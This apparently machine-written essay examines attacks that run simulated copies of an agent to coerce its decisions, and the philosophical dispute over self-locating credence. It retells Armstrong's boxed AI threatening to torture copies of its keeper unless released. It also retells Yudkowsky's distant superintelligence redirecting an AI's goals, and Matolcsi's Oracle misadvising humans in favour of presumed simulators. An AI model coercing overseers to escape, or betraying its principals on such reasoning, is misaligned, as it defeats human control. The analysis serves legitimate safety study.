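# Attacks that run many copies of an AI's situation to control its decisions

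## What the attack is and the reasoning behind it

One way to control an agent's decision is to run many simulated copies of it. The attacker gives every copy the same memories and observations as the original, so none of them can tell whether it is the original or a copy. The attacker then rewards or punishes the copies according to what they choose. If there are many copies, the original has reason to think it is probably one of them, and so has reason to do what the attacker wants. Philosophers and AI safety researchers have discussed the idea since the early 2000s, both as a threat an AI could make against people and as a way to attack or restrain an AI.

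Stuart Armstrong, who studies the risks of advanced AI, posted a well-known version of the attack on the forum LessWrong in 2010, as a short thought experiment. It builds on a common proposal for handling a dangerous AI, which is to run it on an isolated computer, the "box", and let it only exchange text with a human keeper who has the power to release it. In Armstrong's story, the AI has just failed to persuade the keeper to release it, and the keeper is about to leave the room.

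The AI then threatens to create several million perfect, conscious copies of the keeper inside itself and torture each for what the copy would experience as a thousand years, unless the keeper lets it out. A hard-hearted keeper could ignore this threat, since the suffering would fall on others. So the AI adds that it will start every copy in exactly the situation the keeper was in five minutes ago and replay everything that has happened to the keeper since. It will torture only the copies that decide not to release it. The AI then asks how certain the keeper is of being outside the box.

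That question turns an appeal to the keeper's conscience into a threat against the keeper, who might be one of the copies. Each copy has lived through the same five minutes, has read the same green letters on the same terminal and is now weighing the same choice. The threat's future tense can't reassure the keeper that they are the original, because a copy reads the same words. Armstrong also asks readers to suppose that the keeper knows, from the AI's design, that it is trustworthy, so the keeper can't easily dismiss the threat as a bluff.

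Retellings vary the number of copies and what the AI promises or threatens. In *The Hour I First Believed*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, the AI made a million copies of its keeper five minutes ago, so a million and one versions of the keeper are hearing the message and only one is real. In Vice's *How a Superintelligent AI Could Convince You That You're a Simulation*, the number is a trillion, and the AI offers a reward as well as a penalty. Those who open the box live on in euphoria, and those who refuse suffer for ever.

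### The same attack on an AI

The keeper need not be human. Suppose an AI guards a company's servers and a rival wants the passwords. The AI is the target, the agent whose decision the attacker wants to control. The rival is the simulator, who runs the copies and controls what happens to them. A copy is a simulated instance of the target whose observations match the original's, so it cannot tell whether it is the original or a copy. The demand is the act the simulator wants, here handing over the passwords. The stake is the difference between what the simulator does to a copy that complies and what it does to one that refuses.

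The stake can be something other than pain or pleasure. An AI that wants only to fill the universe with paperclips would not mind its copies being tortured, but it would mind losing a chance at more paperclips. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, therefore has the simulator give the AI ten planets in the real universe for each copy that behaves as the simulator wishes.

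The simulator also doesn't have to be in contact with the target. In *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, Yudkowsky (2016) considers a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) in a remote part of the universe, running many copies of an AI built here. The local AI works out that a distant superintelligence would probably do this, concludes that it is probably one of the copies, and acts on that conclusion. Yudkowsky attributes the immediate harm to the local AI's own model of the superintelligence.

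The idea developed over about two decades. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), the philosopher Adam Elga argued that a villain who learns that a duplicate of him exists, and will be tortured unless it surrenders, should take seriously the possibility that he is the duplicate. Rolf Nelson proposed using simulations to deter a hostile AI in *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) and earlier posts, and found Elga's paper only after outlining his own plan. Armstrong's boxed AI followed in 2010. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied the term "anthropic capture" for getting an agent to serve supposed simulators because it thinks it may be simulated. Yudkowsky described distant attackers in 2016 and credited the observation to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who published a related argument that year. In 2022 Nate Soares argued that clever simulation arguments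 would not save humanity from a hostile superintelligence, and Matolcsi replied to him in 2024.

### Why copies should worry the original

A person can know what the world is like and still not know which individual in it they are, or what time it is. Beliefs about these things are called self-locating beliefs. Elga gives the example of O'Leary, who is locked in the trunk of his car overnight. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, and that by two he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes, he knows the full course of the night but not whether it is one o'clock or two.

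Elga uses centred worlds to state this kind of uncertainty exactly. A possible world is a complete way for things to be. A centred world is a triple (w, i, t) of a possible world w, an individual i who exists in it, and a time t, so it describes a complete predicament someone could be in. O'Leary divides his credence (his degree of belief, from 0 to 1) between two centred worlds that differ only in t.

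Under Elga's indifference principle, O'Leary should divide his credence equally. The principle applies to predicaments that feel the same from the inside and belong to the same possible world. Elga rejects the broader rule that all indistinguishable predicaments deserve equal credence as absurd, because everyone would then have to give even odds to being a brain in a vat. Armstrong's keeper can't avoid the principle this way, because if the AI is telling the truth, the keeper and the several million copies are all in the same world. The keeper is unsure where in that world they are, which could be base reality (the level that is not a simulation) or the AI's memory.

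Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument, restated in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (Bostrom, 2025), already compared the number of simulated minds with the number of unsimulated ones. He concludes that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably die out before reaching technological maturity, mature civilisations almost never run many simulations of their own history, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. If civilisations do mature and run many such simulations, simulated people with experiences like ours will vastly outnumber unsimulated ones, so people with those experiences who guess that they are unsimulated will almost always be wrong. Bostrom insists that this differs from the old worry about brains in vats because it follows from what we believe about future technology. He gives a substantial probability to our being in a simulation but sees no radical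 implications for how people should live, though he thinks such considerations may affect what a superintelligence chooses to do. An attacker adds a demand to this argument and deliberately sets the ratio of copies to originals.

Telling an AI that it is in a simulation is much weaker than the attack. The AI may not believe the message, and sending it creates no copies. An AI that does believe it may conclude that its actions have no real consequences, which gives it no reason to prefer one act over another. In the attack, a copy's fate depends on one particular act, and the target concludes that it may be a copy by reasoning about who exists. Yudkowsky's distant superintelligence, for example, sends no message. The difference is smaller when the attacker bluffs. Yudkowsky remarks that the superintelligence would most like to make the local AI expect copies without using any resources to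 run them. The target then has to judge whether the copies exist, as it would judge any other claim.

### When the target yields

To turn its credences into a decision, the target would usually calculate expected value. It multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds the results, and chooses the act with the highest total. If a simulator has announced how many copies there are, the target may be able to get its starting probabilities by counting. Without an announcement, an AI has to compare whole hypotheses about where its observations come from, and one proposal is to start from a simplicity prior, which favours hypotheses with shorter programs. The standard one, the Solomonoff prior, gives each program that generates the observations a weight of 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits. One extra bit halves the weight, and ten extra bits cut it to 1/1024. The lengths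 depend on the choice of programming language, and no computer can calculate the prior exactly, so a real system could only approximate it. Xu, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, following Christiano, argues that many of the programs describe universes whose inhabitants have preferences, and that those inhabitants would try to sway any agent that predicts with this prior. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* challenges that argument, while Matolcsi, in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), thinks that it does not really need the Solomonoff prior.

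The simplest case has N copies, one original, and a target that knows this and gives equal credence to being each of them. Its credence in being a copy is N/(N+1), and its credence in being the original is 1/(N+1). Let c be what yielding costs the target if it is the original, and g what yielding gains it if it is a copy, both measured against refusing. The expected gain from yielding is

[N/(N+1)] × g − [1/(N+1)] × c = (N × g − c)/(N+1).

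The target yields exactly when this is positive, which means N × g is greater than c. Threats and promises affect this condition in the same way, because g is only the difference between what happens to a copy if it complies and what happens if it refuses.

With a million copies and g = 1, the target is 99.9999 per cent sure that it is a copy. If the original would lose 500,000 by yielding, the target's expected gain from yielding is 500,000/1,000,001, or about 0.5, so it yields. If the original would lose a billion, the target expects to lose about 999 by yielding, so it refuses, even though it is just as sure that it is a copy. To win, the attacker would need more than a billion copies, or would have to raise g above 1,000 for each of the million.

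An agent can therefore be almost certain that it is simulated and still be right, by its own standards, to act for the one case in which it is not. The condition also means that controlling a powerful AI takes more resources, because an AI with a lot to lose in base reality has a large c. Yudkowsky thinks that a distant superintelligence might still find the attack worthwhile if running a modest number of copies gave it control of everything that AIs like ours would otherwise reach.

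A target that does not know how many copies exist can decide using p, the probability it assigns to being a copy. It yields when p × g is greater than (1 − p) × c, where g is what a copy gains by yielding and c is what the original loses. In Matolcsi's offer, a copy gains ten planets and the original gives up one, so an AI that values planets in proportion to their number should accept once p passes 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Generous terms can therefore make up for a small number of copies.

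### What the condition takes for granted

The copies have to be indistinguishable from the original. A keeper whose terminal shows green letters can ignore any number of copies whose terminals show amber ones. Armstrong's AI claims to reproduce its keeper's whole mind several million times over on the hardware in its box, even though it has met the keeper only through a text terminal. Bostrom points out that simulators could save computing power by filling in details only when someone looks and editing the memory of anyone who notices a flaw, though this helps a mature civilisation more than a boxed machine. The dispute over whether anyone can carry out the attack is largely about how much computing such copies would take and what the target could check.

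The target also has to care what happens to it if it is a copy. If an AI's goals concern only base reality, a reward inside the simulation is worth nothing to it, so its g is zero and no number of copies will change its decision. Nelson listed goals that refer explicitly to things "outside any simulation" among the features that would make an AI impossible to deter in this way. The view that a target should act as though it is real builds on the same idea, since the original's choice may affect far more than a copy's.

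The keeper may also doubt that the simulator has run any copies or that it would carry out its threat. If a keeper thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the AI has run any copies, the keeper's credence in being a copy cannot rise above one in ten, however many copies the AI claims, unless the number claimed is itself evidence that they exist. With g = 1, this keeper should yield only if the loss from yielding is below about 0.11, while a keeper who fully believed in a million copies would yield at any loss up to a million. Even a simulator that has run the copies may not follow through, because once the target has refused, torturing them uses computing time and gains the simulator nothing. A second simulator might also be running copies of the same target and rewarding the ones that refuse, which would shrink g or make it negative. How such competition would turn out is a separate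 dispute.

The derivation treats N as fixed while the target decides. But an attacker who can predict the target has little reason to build copies of an agent that would refuse. Many of the first replies to Armstrong made this argument and recommended a firm policy of shutting down any AI that makes such a threat. On that view, the target should ask which policy would have kept the copies from existing, because it is too late to compare N × g with c once they exist.

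Making more copies puts more pressure on the original because it gives equal credence to being the original and to being each copy. Elga argues that the original cannot reasonably rely on its memories to stay confident that it is the original, because every copy has the same memories and would trust them just as firmly. If the original could reasonably remain 99.9 per cent sure, whatever it learned about copies, it would give in only if a copy stood to gain more than 999 times what the original stood to lose, however many copies the attacker made.

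## The view that a copied agent should surrender, and the dispute over its odds

Elga makes the most detailed case for giving in, using a villain who faces the simplest form of the attack, with one copy and an attacker who never lies. Dr. Evil sits in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, ready to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message that doesn't address him by name. The Force has built a replica of his battlestation in its laboratory and put a duplicate of him, called "Dup", inside. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so Dup is reading the same message. If Dup does what amounts to deactivating the battlestation and surrendering within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

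Elga argues that Dr. Evil should surrender because he can't tell whether he is Dr. Evil or Dup, and his plans are not worth the risk of torture. Dr. Evil remembers growing up as a young evil mastermind, but he knows that Dup seems to remember it too. Elga rejects the alternative, in which Dr. Evil decides beforehand to stay certain that he is Dr. Evil, whatever copies his enemies make. In that case, Dr. Evil would grant that Dup will feel just as certain and be wrong, but would regard that as Dup's bad luck.

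Elga argues that Dr. Evil can still trust his memories as an accurate record of what happened to Dr. Evil, while doubting that he is Dr. Evil. In a note, Elga adds that this partial trust is reasonable only if Dr. Evil believes that people can be duplicated but that nobody can fabricate memories from scratch. An AI has less reason to rule out fabricated memories, since whoever runs a copy of it may also be able to write its records.

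### Equal credence within one world

Elga's indifference principle is that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence. Two centred worlds are "similar" if they share a possible world and feel the same from the inside. Dr. Evil and Dup meet both conditions, so Dr. Evil should be 50 per cent confident that he is Dup. With one copy, he should surrender if g is greater than c, meaning that he would rather lose his plans than be tortured.

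The restriction to a single world is Elga's defence against general scepticism. Some sceptical hypotheses contradict most of what a person believes, such as that nothing exists except one deluded brain in a vat. Elga thinks people can reasonably give these very little credence even when they can't rule them out. A different kind of doubt arises only for someone who already believes that their present state occurs more than once. The philosopher Hartry Field used to tell a story about a maintenance man who, while dusting brains in vats, notices that the program feeding them experiences is labelled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". The man can wonder whether he is one of the brains without changing his beliefs about what the world contains. Elga thinks he should wonder, and that if there are very many such brains, he should be confident that he is one.

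In *Indifference*, a blog post on Elga's paper, Schwarz finds the restriction arbitrary. He asks why it should matter whether two candidates share a world, any more than whether they share a city. He also thinks the restriction fails to keep scepticism out, because a sceptic with enough skill and money could win any argument by building brains in vats that match the opponent. Nobody can be sure that no such brain exists anywhere in space and time, so some of the doubt would spread to ordinary beliefs, such as the belief that one has hands.

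Schwarz rejects the principle because of this consequence, but the consequence also fairly describes how the attack works. Elga can reply that building the brains changes what the world contains, so beliefs should change too. Schwarz would instead give equal credence only to possibilities that fit both a person's evidence and their prior beliefs equally well, which lets Dr. Evil remain unmoved by the threat. A target that followed this rule could ignore copies made after it had formed a firm view of where it was. Its copies would inherit that view and refuse just as confidently, and the attacker would punish them.

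### Elga's three duplication cases

Elga also tries to prove that the odds must be even, starting with a case he calls Duplication. Researchers duplicate a man named Al while he sleeps, and the next morning Al and the duplicate wake in states that feel the same. Al knew the plan in advance, so the only thing he doesn't know is which of the two he is.

To get a number out of this, Elga adds a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads. In Toss and Duplication, the researchers toss the coin after Al falls asleep and then duplicate him however it lands. The toss makes no difference to the duplication, so Al's credence that he is Al should be the same as before. He now has four possible predicaments: heads and he is Al (HA), heads and he is the duplicate (HD), tails and he is Al (TA), and tails and he is the duplicate (TD). Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe on waking:

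- His credence in heads should be 10 per cent, because he knew the coin's bias and has learned nothing about how it fell.
- His credence in heads, given that he is Al, should also be 10 per cent, because the toss has no bearing on who he is.
- His credence in heads, given that either HA or TD is true, should be 10 per cent as well.

The rest is arithmetic. The claims about HA, TA and TD give

P(HA) / [P(HA) + P(TA)] = 0.1 and P(HA) / [P(HA) + P(TD)] = 0.1.

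The two fractions are equal and have the same numerator, so P(TA) equals P(TD). Tails has a probability of 90 per cent, so TA and TD get 45 per cent each. HA must then be 5 per cent, and so must HD. Al's credence that he is Al is the sum of HA and TA, which is 50 per cent. An appendix extends the proof to people who are unsure about many other things, by considering only their credences given that they are in one of two similar predicaments.

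Elga knows that the claim about HA and TD is the controversial one, and he defends it with a case he calls Coma. The researchers toss the coin and duplicate Al as before, but they wake only Al if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes therefore knows that either HA or TD is true. Elga argues that this person's credence in heads should still be 10 per cent, since Al was sure of that chance before he slept and has neither gained nor lost any information about the toss. If Al could trust his memories, he would be relieved to have woken. But the duplicate would think the same, and Al could have predicted the night before that whoever woke would think so.

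Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should surrender, though he is not entirely comfortable with this. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state as his own and facing torture if it surrendered. With 200 of them, his credence in being Dup would be only 1 in 202. The Force could respond with thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga dislikes the thought that the fate of the Earth could depend on a "brain race".

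### Whether Coma proves anything

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo argue in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (2021) that the proof is circular. Al did lose information overnight, because he went to sleep certain that he was Al and woke up unsure. But he also gained the information that if he is Al, the coin landed heads, so anything that makes him think he is Al should raise his credence in heads.

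To show this, they let Al begin with any credence a that he is Al in Toss and Duplication. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, then gives his credence in heads when he wakes in Coma:

0.1a / [0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)].

The answer is Elga's 10 per cent only if a is 50 per cent. If a is 90 per cent, the answer is 50 per cent, and if a is 99 per cent, it is about 92 per cent. Elga's figure for Coma is therefore correct only if the indifference principle already holds. Working backwards from the answer in Coma gives the value of a that Al started with, and no starting value leads to a contradiction.

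Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, argues that Elga relies on the kind of mistake that leads people to stay with their first choice in the Monty Hall problem. In that problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and a host who knows where the prize is opens another door with nothing behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins two times in three. Suppose the contestant picks door 1 and the host opens door 3. If the prize is behind door 2, the host had to open door 3, but if it is behind door 1, he would have opened door 3 only half the time. Many people ignore this difference and think the two closed doors are equally good. *Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty*, a reply to the philosopher Luc Bovens, describes the general error as overlooking that people who learn something also learn that this piece of information reached them, out of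 several that might have.

The same complaint applies to Coma. For someone whose credence in being Al is a, the probability of waking is a if the coin landed heads and 1 − a if it landed tails. Elga treats these as equal when he says that waking gives no information about the toss. But the comparison is a little unfair to him, because the rules of the game show fairly conclusively that staying is a mistake, while the two probabilities in Coma depend on a, which is the number in dispute. If a is one half, Elga is right.

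Elga replied to Azhar and colleagues by email that the argument is not circular if one accepts the claim about HA and TD as a premise that is appealing in its own right. They agreed, but said they did not find it appealing. Elga's position has some merit. If researchers ran Coma on a thousand people, about 100 originals and 900 duplicates would wake. If they all woke up 50 per cent confident of heads, the coin would have landed heads for only about a tenth of them. Exactly one person wakes in each run, so this count doesn't depend on how one weighs originals against duplicates.

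Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, accepts the 10 per cent figure for someone who has been given the information, but denies that it has to carry over to Al in Toss and Duplication, who has not. The informed person has only two possibilities left, and they belong to different worlds, one where the coin landed heads and one where it landed tails, so the coin's bias can settle how likely each one is. Part of Al's uncertainty, by contrast, is about which person he is within a single world. Azhar and colleagues accept that the informed person's answer carries over to Al but deny that it is 10 per cent. Elga's argument needs both the figure and the carry-over. A drawback of Adlam's position is that it breaks the usual link between what people believe conditionally and what they should believe once they learn that the condition holds.

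The attack could still work even if the proof fails. Azhar and colleagues still regard even odds as a reasonable default for someone with no reason to favour either identity, and they think Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans. But they deny that he must accept those odds. Their analysis allows a target to start out 99 per cent sure of being the original, although it would need some reason for being so sure.

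### Whether ignorance justifies a number

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, thinks even odds are the wrong response to this kind of ignorance. He distinguishes risk from uncertainty, following the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. A roulette player faces risk, because she has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. Nobody has comparable grounds for a precise probability that an American city will suffer a nuclear attack this century, so that is a matter of uncertainty. Weatherson thinks people need such grounds to be entitled to a precise probability, and that Elga assigns one without them.

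Weatherson represents uncertainty with a set of probability functions, so that a person's credence covers a range. Al can treat his two possible identities alike by giving each the range from 0.4 to 0.6, or from 0 to 1, rather than exactly one half. Weatherson explains Coma with a story about a gambler, Mack, who rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane knows his method but nothing about the horses. When she hears Mack celebrating a win, she learns that the number on the die is the number of the winning horse. She had a precise probability for each number, but now has reason to be as uncertain about the die as she is about the race. In the same way, Al's credence in heads can widen into a range when he learns that the coin's result is tied to who he is. Weatherson argues that a person need not leave a credence unchanged just because they have no reason to raise or lower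 it.

Builes, in *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, defends a refined version of Elga's principle and thinks probability ranges are no less arbitrary than single numbers. If two people who match exactly are in two matching rooms, it is hard to see why either should give being in the first room a range from 0.317 to 0.753 rather than from 0.292 to 0.819. The least arbitrary range runs from 0 to 1, but on the usual reading a person with that range is no more confident that 2 + 2 = 4 than that they are in the first room. Builes also points out that uneven odds lead to an odd disagreement. Suppose Dr. Evil is 90 per cent sure that he is safe on the moon. Dup has the same evidence and reasons in the same way, so he is also 90 per cent sure that he is safe. Each thinks the other is probably the one in danger, whereas with even odds they would agree.

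A target with a range of credences in being a copy still has to decide what to do, and Weatherson admits that this sort of ignorance gives little guidance. One standard rule, minimax regret, is to choose the act whose worst possible mistake loses the least. If the range runs from 0 to 1, the most the target can lose by mistakenly yielding is c, and the most it can lose by mistakenly refusing is g. It should therefore yield when g is greater than c, which for Dr. Evil is the same condition as under even odds.

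The results differ with more copies. With a million copies, g = 1 and a loss of 500,000, equal credence leads the target to yield. A target with the full range refuses, because the number of copies no longer affects its choice. But an attacker could overcome this by raising the stake for a single copy above 500,000. Weatherson's view therefore protects the target only when the threat to each copy is mild, however many copies there are.

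### Infinite duplicates and the meaning of evidence

Weatherson also argues that the indifference principle leads to incoherence. He imagines that Dr. Evil has made infinitely many duplicates of a woman named Morgan and written a serial number on each in invisible ink. If Morgan gives every number the same credence, that credence must be zero, because infinitely many equal positive credences would add up to more than one. But the zeros add up to zero, and the total should be one because she is certain to have some number. This breaks countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of exclusive possibilities is the sum of their probabilities.

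His other case needs only the possibility of infinitely many people. Dr. Evil rolls a fair die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on six. On any other roll he provisionally releases him, makes two duplicates of him and rolls again for both, and he keeps doubling the group until he rolls a six. Whichever of these people Odysseus is, the next roll gives him a one in six chance of torture. But if he counts everyone who was ever in the game, Dr. Evil tortures more than half of them whenever it ends. He tortures one out of one if it ends on the first roll, two out of three if it ends on the second, and four out of seven if it ends on the third.

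Builes is willing to give up countable additivity, or else to limit the principle to worlds with finitely many candidates. That limit resolves Morgan's case but does little to resolve Odysseus's, since every outcome of his game with nonzero probability involves finitely many people. Neither case should reassure a target much, because an attacker with a finite computer has to stop doubling at some point, and once the game has a last round, the two calculations no longer have to conflict. A principle that fails for unlimited games may still be good enough for a threat involving one copy or a million.

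Elga's definition of similarity also needs repair, because his principle covers only complete predicaments. Weatherson imagines a chemist, Leslie, who is unsure of the exact half-life of a new element. She gives zero credence to each of the infinitely many exact values, and therefore to each complete predicament. She can then satisfy the principle whatever she believes about who or when she is. Dr. Evil could escape his dilemma in the same way, by hearing about such an element. Weatherson suggests a stronger principle that rules this out.

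Copies that differ slightly from one another raise a further problem. Weatherson describes a thousand duplicates in cells whose colours shift gradually from green through blue, red and yellow and back to green. Nobody can tell neighbouring cells apart, so if indistinguishable cells get equal credence, every cell does, and someone looking at a green wall would think they might well be in the red cell. He suggests counting two predicaments as similar only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same other predicaments. This gives a target good reason to ignore copies that differ noticeably from it, even if a chain of intermediate copies connects them.

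The definition of evidence matters more to the attack. Elga assumes that people whose experiences feel the same have the same evidence. Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, hold that a person's evidence depends on what they know, and so on their actual surroundings. On this view, if Dr. Evil knows that he is on the moon, he has evidence that Dup lacks. Builes accommodates both views by applying his principle only to predicaments that are compatible with a person's evidence, however evidence is defined. A target that accepted Williamson's view could refuse to surrender and be right if it was the original. A copy that reasoned the same way would also refuse, thinking it had evidence it did not have. The view may explain why the original's confidence is justified, but it gives the target no way to tell whether it is the original.

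### Copies elsewhere, and copies that may not exist

Whether a copy counts under the principle depends on what belongs to the same world. Builes takes a world to be the whole of reality, which makes the answer depend on views about time. Eternalists think past, present and future things all exist, so they should count copies that run at any time. Presentists think only present things exist, so for them a copy that runs tomorrow is not yet part of the world. Because Bostrom's simulation argument counts minds across all of history, Builes thinks presentists can resist it in a way that eternalists cannot.

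Armstrong's AI threatens to run its copies after the keeper has heard the threat, but this delay doesn't let a presentist keeper rule out being a copy. The principle gives no guidance about copies at other times, and the keeper still needs some credence about which time is present. Builes suggests that a presentist might reasonably treat two candidate times as equally likely. If the original exists at one time and a million copies exist at another, this lowers the keeper's credence in being a copy from 99.9999 per cent to 50 per cent. The attacker could respond by running the copies one after another, which would give the keeper a million times to consider. Similar questions arise about other universes. On Builes's view, their inhabitants count if those universes really exist.

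The principle also doesn't settle whether any copies exist, since a world with copies and a world without them are different worlds. Carlsmith (2022) takes up this wider question in *A Stranger Priority?*, a doctoral thesis on philosophical problems for people trying to do the most good. He compares two rules for reasoning from the fact that one exists. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were a random member of some group of observers in their world. Under the self-indication assumption, which Carlsmith prefers, they also favour each hypothesis in proportion to how many people would be in their situation if it were true.

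The choice makes a large difference to a target that doubts the attacker. Suppose again that the keeper sees a one in ten chance that the AI has run any copies, and that if it has, it has run a million. If the keeper samples only from people in its exact situation, its credence in being a copy stays at about one in ten, and it gives in only if the original would lose very little. Under self-indication, the odds that it is a copy are about 100,000 to 1, and with g = 1 it gives in at any loss up to about 100,000. An attacker could exploit this by claiming ever larger numbers, as long as the keeper's doubts grew more slowly than the claims. The best-known objection to self-indication, the Presumptuous Philosopher, is that it makes people absurdly confident in theories with large populations before anyone has tested them. Carlsmith thinks we should consider accepting that result, but a target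 that accepted it would be much easier to bluff.

It is also unclear which observations the target can use to estimate the number of copies. Carlsmith distinguishes simulation arguments that rest on empirical assumptions, such as how much computing power advanced civilisations have, from those that do not, which he thinks are better. Most versions of the attack rest on such assumptions, because the target has to believe that its attacker has enough computing power. If the simulator can write a copy's records, a target that concludes it is probably a copy has less reason to trust the records that led it to that conclusion. Elga avoids this problem by ruling out fabricated memories and making the Force perfectly honest.

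### If no credence is compelled

Adlam goes further than Elga's other critics and argues that rationality doesn't require any particular division of credence between copies in the same world. In other cases of uncertainty about one's location, credence has something to match. A person who wakes without a clock, for example, can estimate the time from how long people usually sleep. Dr. Evil has nothing comparable, because no process places him in one of two bodies. Paul Christiano objects to equal credence for a different reason, arguing that a uniform prior over observers is a failure of learning.

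Adlam argues that even counting each conscious individual once needs a defence. Someone who treats "one" and "not one" as equally likely results of a die roll gets the wrong probability for a one, and facts about how people throw dice explain why. No such facts can establish that copies should count equally rather than, say, in proportion to their mass. In the 2026 essay *Questioning Self-Location*, Adlam applies this to the simulation argument and concludes that people who believe most minds like theirs are simulated may still think that they themselves are probably not.

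The target could then assign a high credence to being the original, but this may not protect it, given what Adlam says such a credence means in practice. Exact copies all reason in the same way, so none of them can adopt a strategy that favours itself over the others. Each is in effect choosing for the whole group, and its credences record how much it cares about what happens to each member. In the 2026 essay, she imagines seven duplicates, each with a different hair colour, who have to bet on their own colour. If the red-haired duplicate will die shortly afterwards, the group might reasonably bet in a way that benefits only the other six. Armstrong made a similar point in what he calls anthropic decision theory, in which agents choose according to how much they care about the others in their position.

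A target that accepts this should first decide on w, the weight it gives to one copy's fate compared with the original's. It should yield when w × N × g is greater than c. With a million copies, g = 1 and a cost to the original of c = 500,000, it yields if it cares about copies and the original equally (w = 1), but refuses if w = 0.4, because the total is then 400,000. Calling itself "probably the original" only gives less weight to the copies, and it may be one of them. If it is, the label does not protect it, because the attacker will carry out the threat whatever the target believes.

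This is harder for a target that cares only about itself, whichever one it is, because that preference doesn't fix a value for w. It can choose a weight anyway, or it can compare its worst mistakes and yield when g is greater than c. The choice may be easier for an AI whose designers have given it goals that fix w. If its goals concern only base reality, and no copy's choice has any effect there, w is zero. If it cares about the rewards that each running instance of it receives, w is one, and the attacker can win by making enough copies.

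## The view that a distant superintelligence can capture an AI it never meets

The local AI in Yudkowsky's argument gets no message like the one Dr. Evil receives about his duplicate, because the superintelligence that captures the AI is too far away for any signal to pass between them.

Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with AIs whose goals refer to whatever lies behind their inputs. An AI of the type he calls DWIM, for "do what I mean", identifies its programmers as the cause of the keystrokes it receives, models them and tries to do what they really wanted. Suppose a superintelligence runs a million copies of this AI. Nearly all the AIs in this position then receive their keystrokes from the superintelligence's computer. An AI that gives equal credence to being each of them will conclude that its own keystrokes probably come from there too. It still wants to serve whoever is behind the keyboard,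 but it now thinks this is the superintelligence.

The attack changes whom the DWIM AI is trying to help, without any threat or offer. Armstrong's keeper gives in because of what might happen to a copy, but the DWIM AI never has to weigh g against c. Yudkowsky therefore describes the attack as changing the AI's most probable environment. The simulator decides what the copies' world is like, so it can change any other fact about that environment in the same way.

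### Why the distant superintelligence would run the copies

The copies have no physical effect on the AI they are meant to influence, so a superintelligence that considered only the physical consequences of its acts would have no reason to make them. Yudkowsky assumes instead that the superintelligence uses a logical decision theory, which means it chooses as though it were deciding the result of its reasoning everywhere that reasoning happens, including inside an accurate model of it.

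The superintelligence can expect some AIs elsewhere to model it. If it decides to run copies of an AI's situation, any AI that relies on an accurate model of it will predict this and conclude that it is probably a copy itself. The superintelligence therefore has a reason to run the copies, since an accurate model would also reveal a decision not to, and it would then gain no influence. The local AI can follow the same reasoning, so it expects the copies to exist without any outside evidence of them.

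Yudkowsky thinks a bluff would work only on an AI with a poor model of the superintelligence. If the local AI can detect the bluff, the superintelligence has to spend computing power on real copies. A more capable local AI is harder to fool, but it also has more reason to think the copies exist.

Yudkowsky thinks these attacks would take very few resources compared with what the superintelligence could gain, because it only has to simulate AIs as they are before they become vastly more powerful. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, imagines a one in a billion chance that a galaxy-spanning civilisation uses a billionth of its resources to simulate minds that believe they live in their species' most important millennium. He argues that even then, the simulated instances would vastly outweigh the real ones.

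A rough calculation supports Matolcsi. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, a thousand years is about a ten-millionth of the Sun's lifetime, and human brains use about a millionth of the energy that reaches Earth. The product is about 4 × 10^(−23) of the Sun's lifetime output. Matolcsi's two factors of one billionth multiply to 10^(−18), which is more than 20,000 times as much, and most stars probably have no inhabited planet. The comparison assumes that simulating a mind takes no more energy than running a brain.

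Yudkowsky expects the attack to succeed by default if three conditions hold:

- The local AI works out the causes of its inputs by naturalised induction, which means treating itself as a part of the physical world, or by something similar.
- It thinks that distant superintelligences probably use logical decision theories and care about what happens in our part of the universe.
- A change in its beliefs about its environment can redirect its goals.

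The second condition is the hardest to assess because the local AI has never observed such a superintelligence and must judge from theory how one would reason and what it would want. The third condition depends on the local AI's design, and building an AI that wants nothing and only makes predictions might seem an easy way to avoid it.

### Matolcsi's Oracle

Matolcsi tells a story about such an AI in his 2024 post on the Solomonoff prior. Humanity has built a superintelligent Oracle that always gives its honest best prediction of what it will observe. A neighbouring alien civilisation is demanding territory, and the humans can go to war or give in. For each choice, they ask the Oracle how likely their president is to approve, ten years later, of how they handled the crisis. By any ordinary calculation they would win the war, and the demands are harmful and unjust, so the Oracle should predict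 that approval is more likely if they go to war.

The Oracle then asks whether it is in a simulation. Simulating only an Oracle and its observations takes very little computation, so there could be millions of simulated decisions for every real decision of this importance. The Oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation and considers why anyone would run it. One natural reason is to influence real Oracles that reason this way.

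To work out what the simulators want, the Oracle studies which civilisations are likely to arise and run such simulations. It finds that the aliens' values are probably more common among those civilisations than humanity's, so the simulators probably want the aliens to gain. The simulators will therefore show it a president who disapproves if it recommends war and approves if it recommends giving in. The Oracle reports that giving in is more likely to win the president's approval, and the humans hand over the territory.

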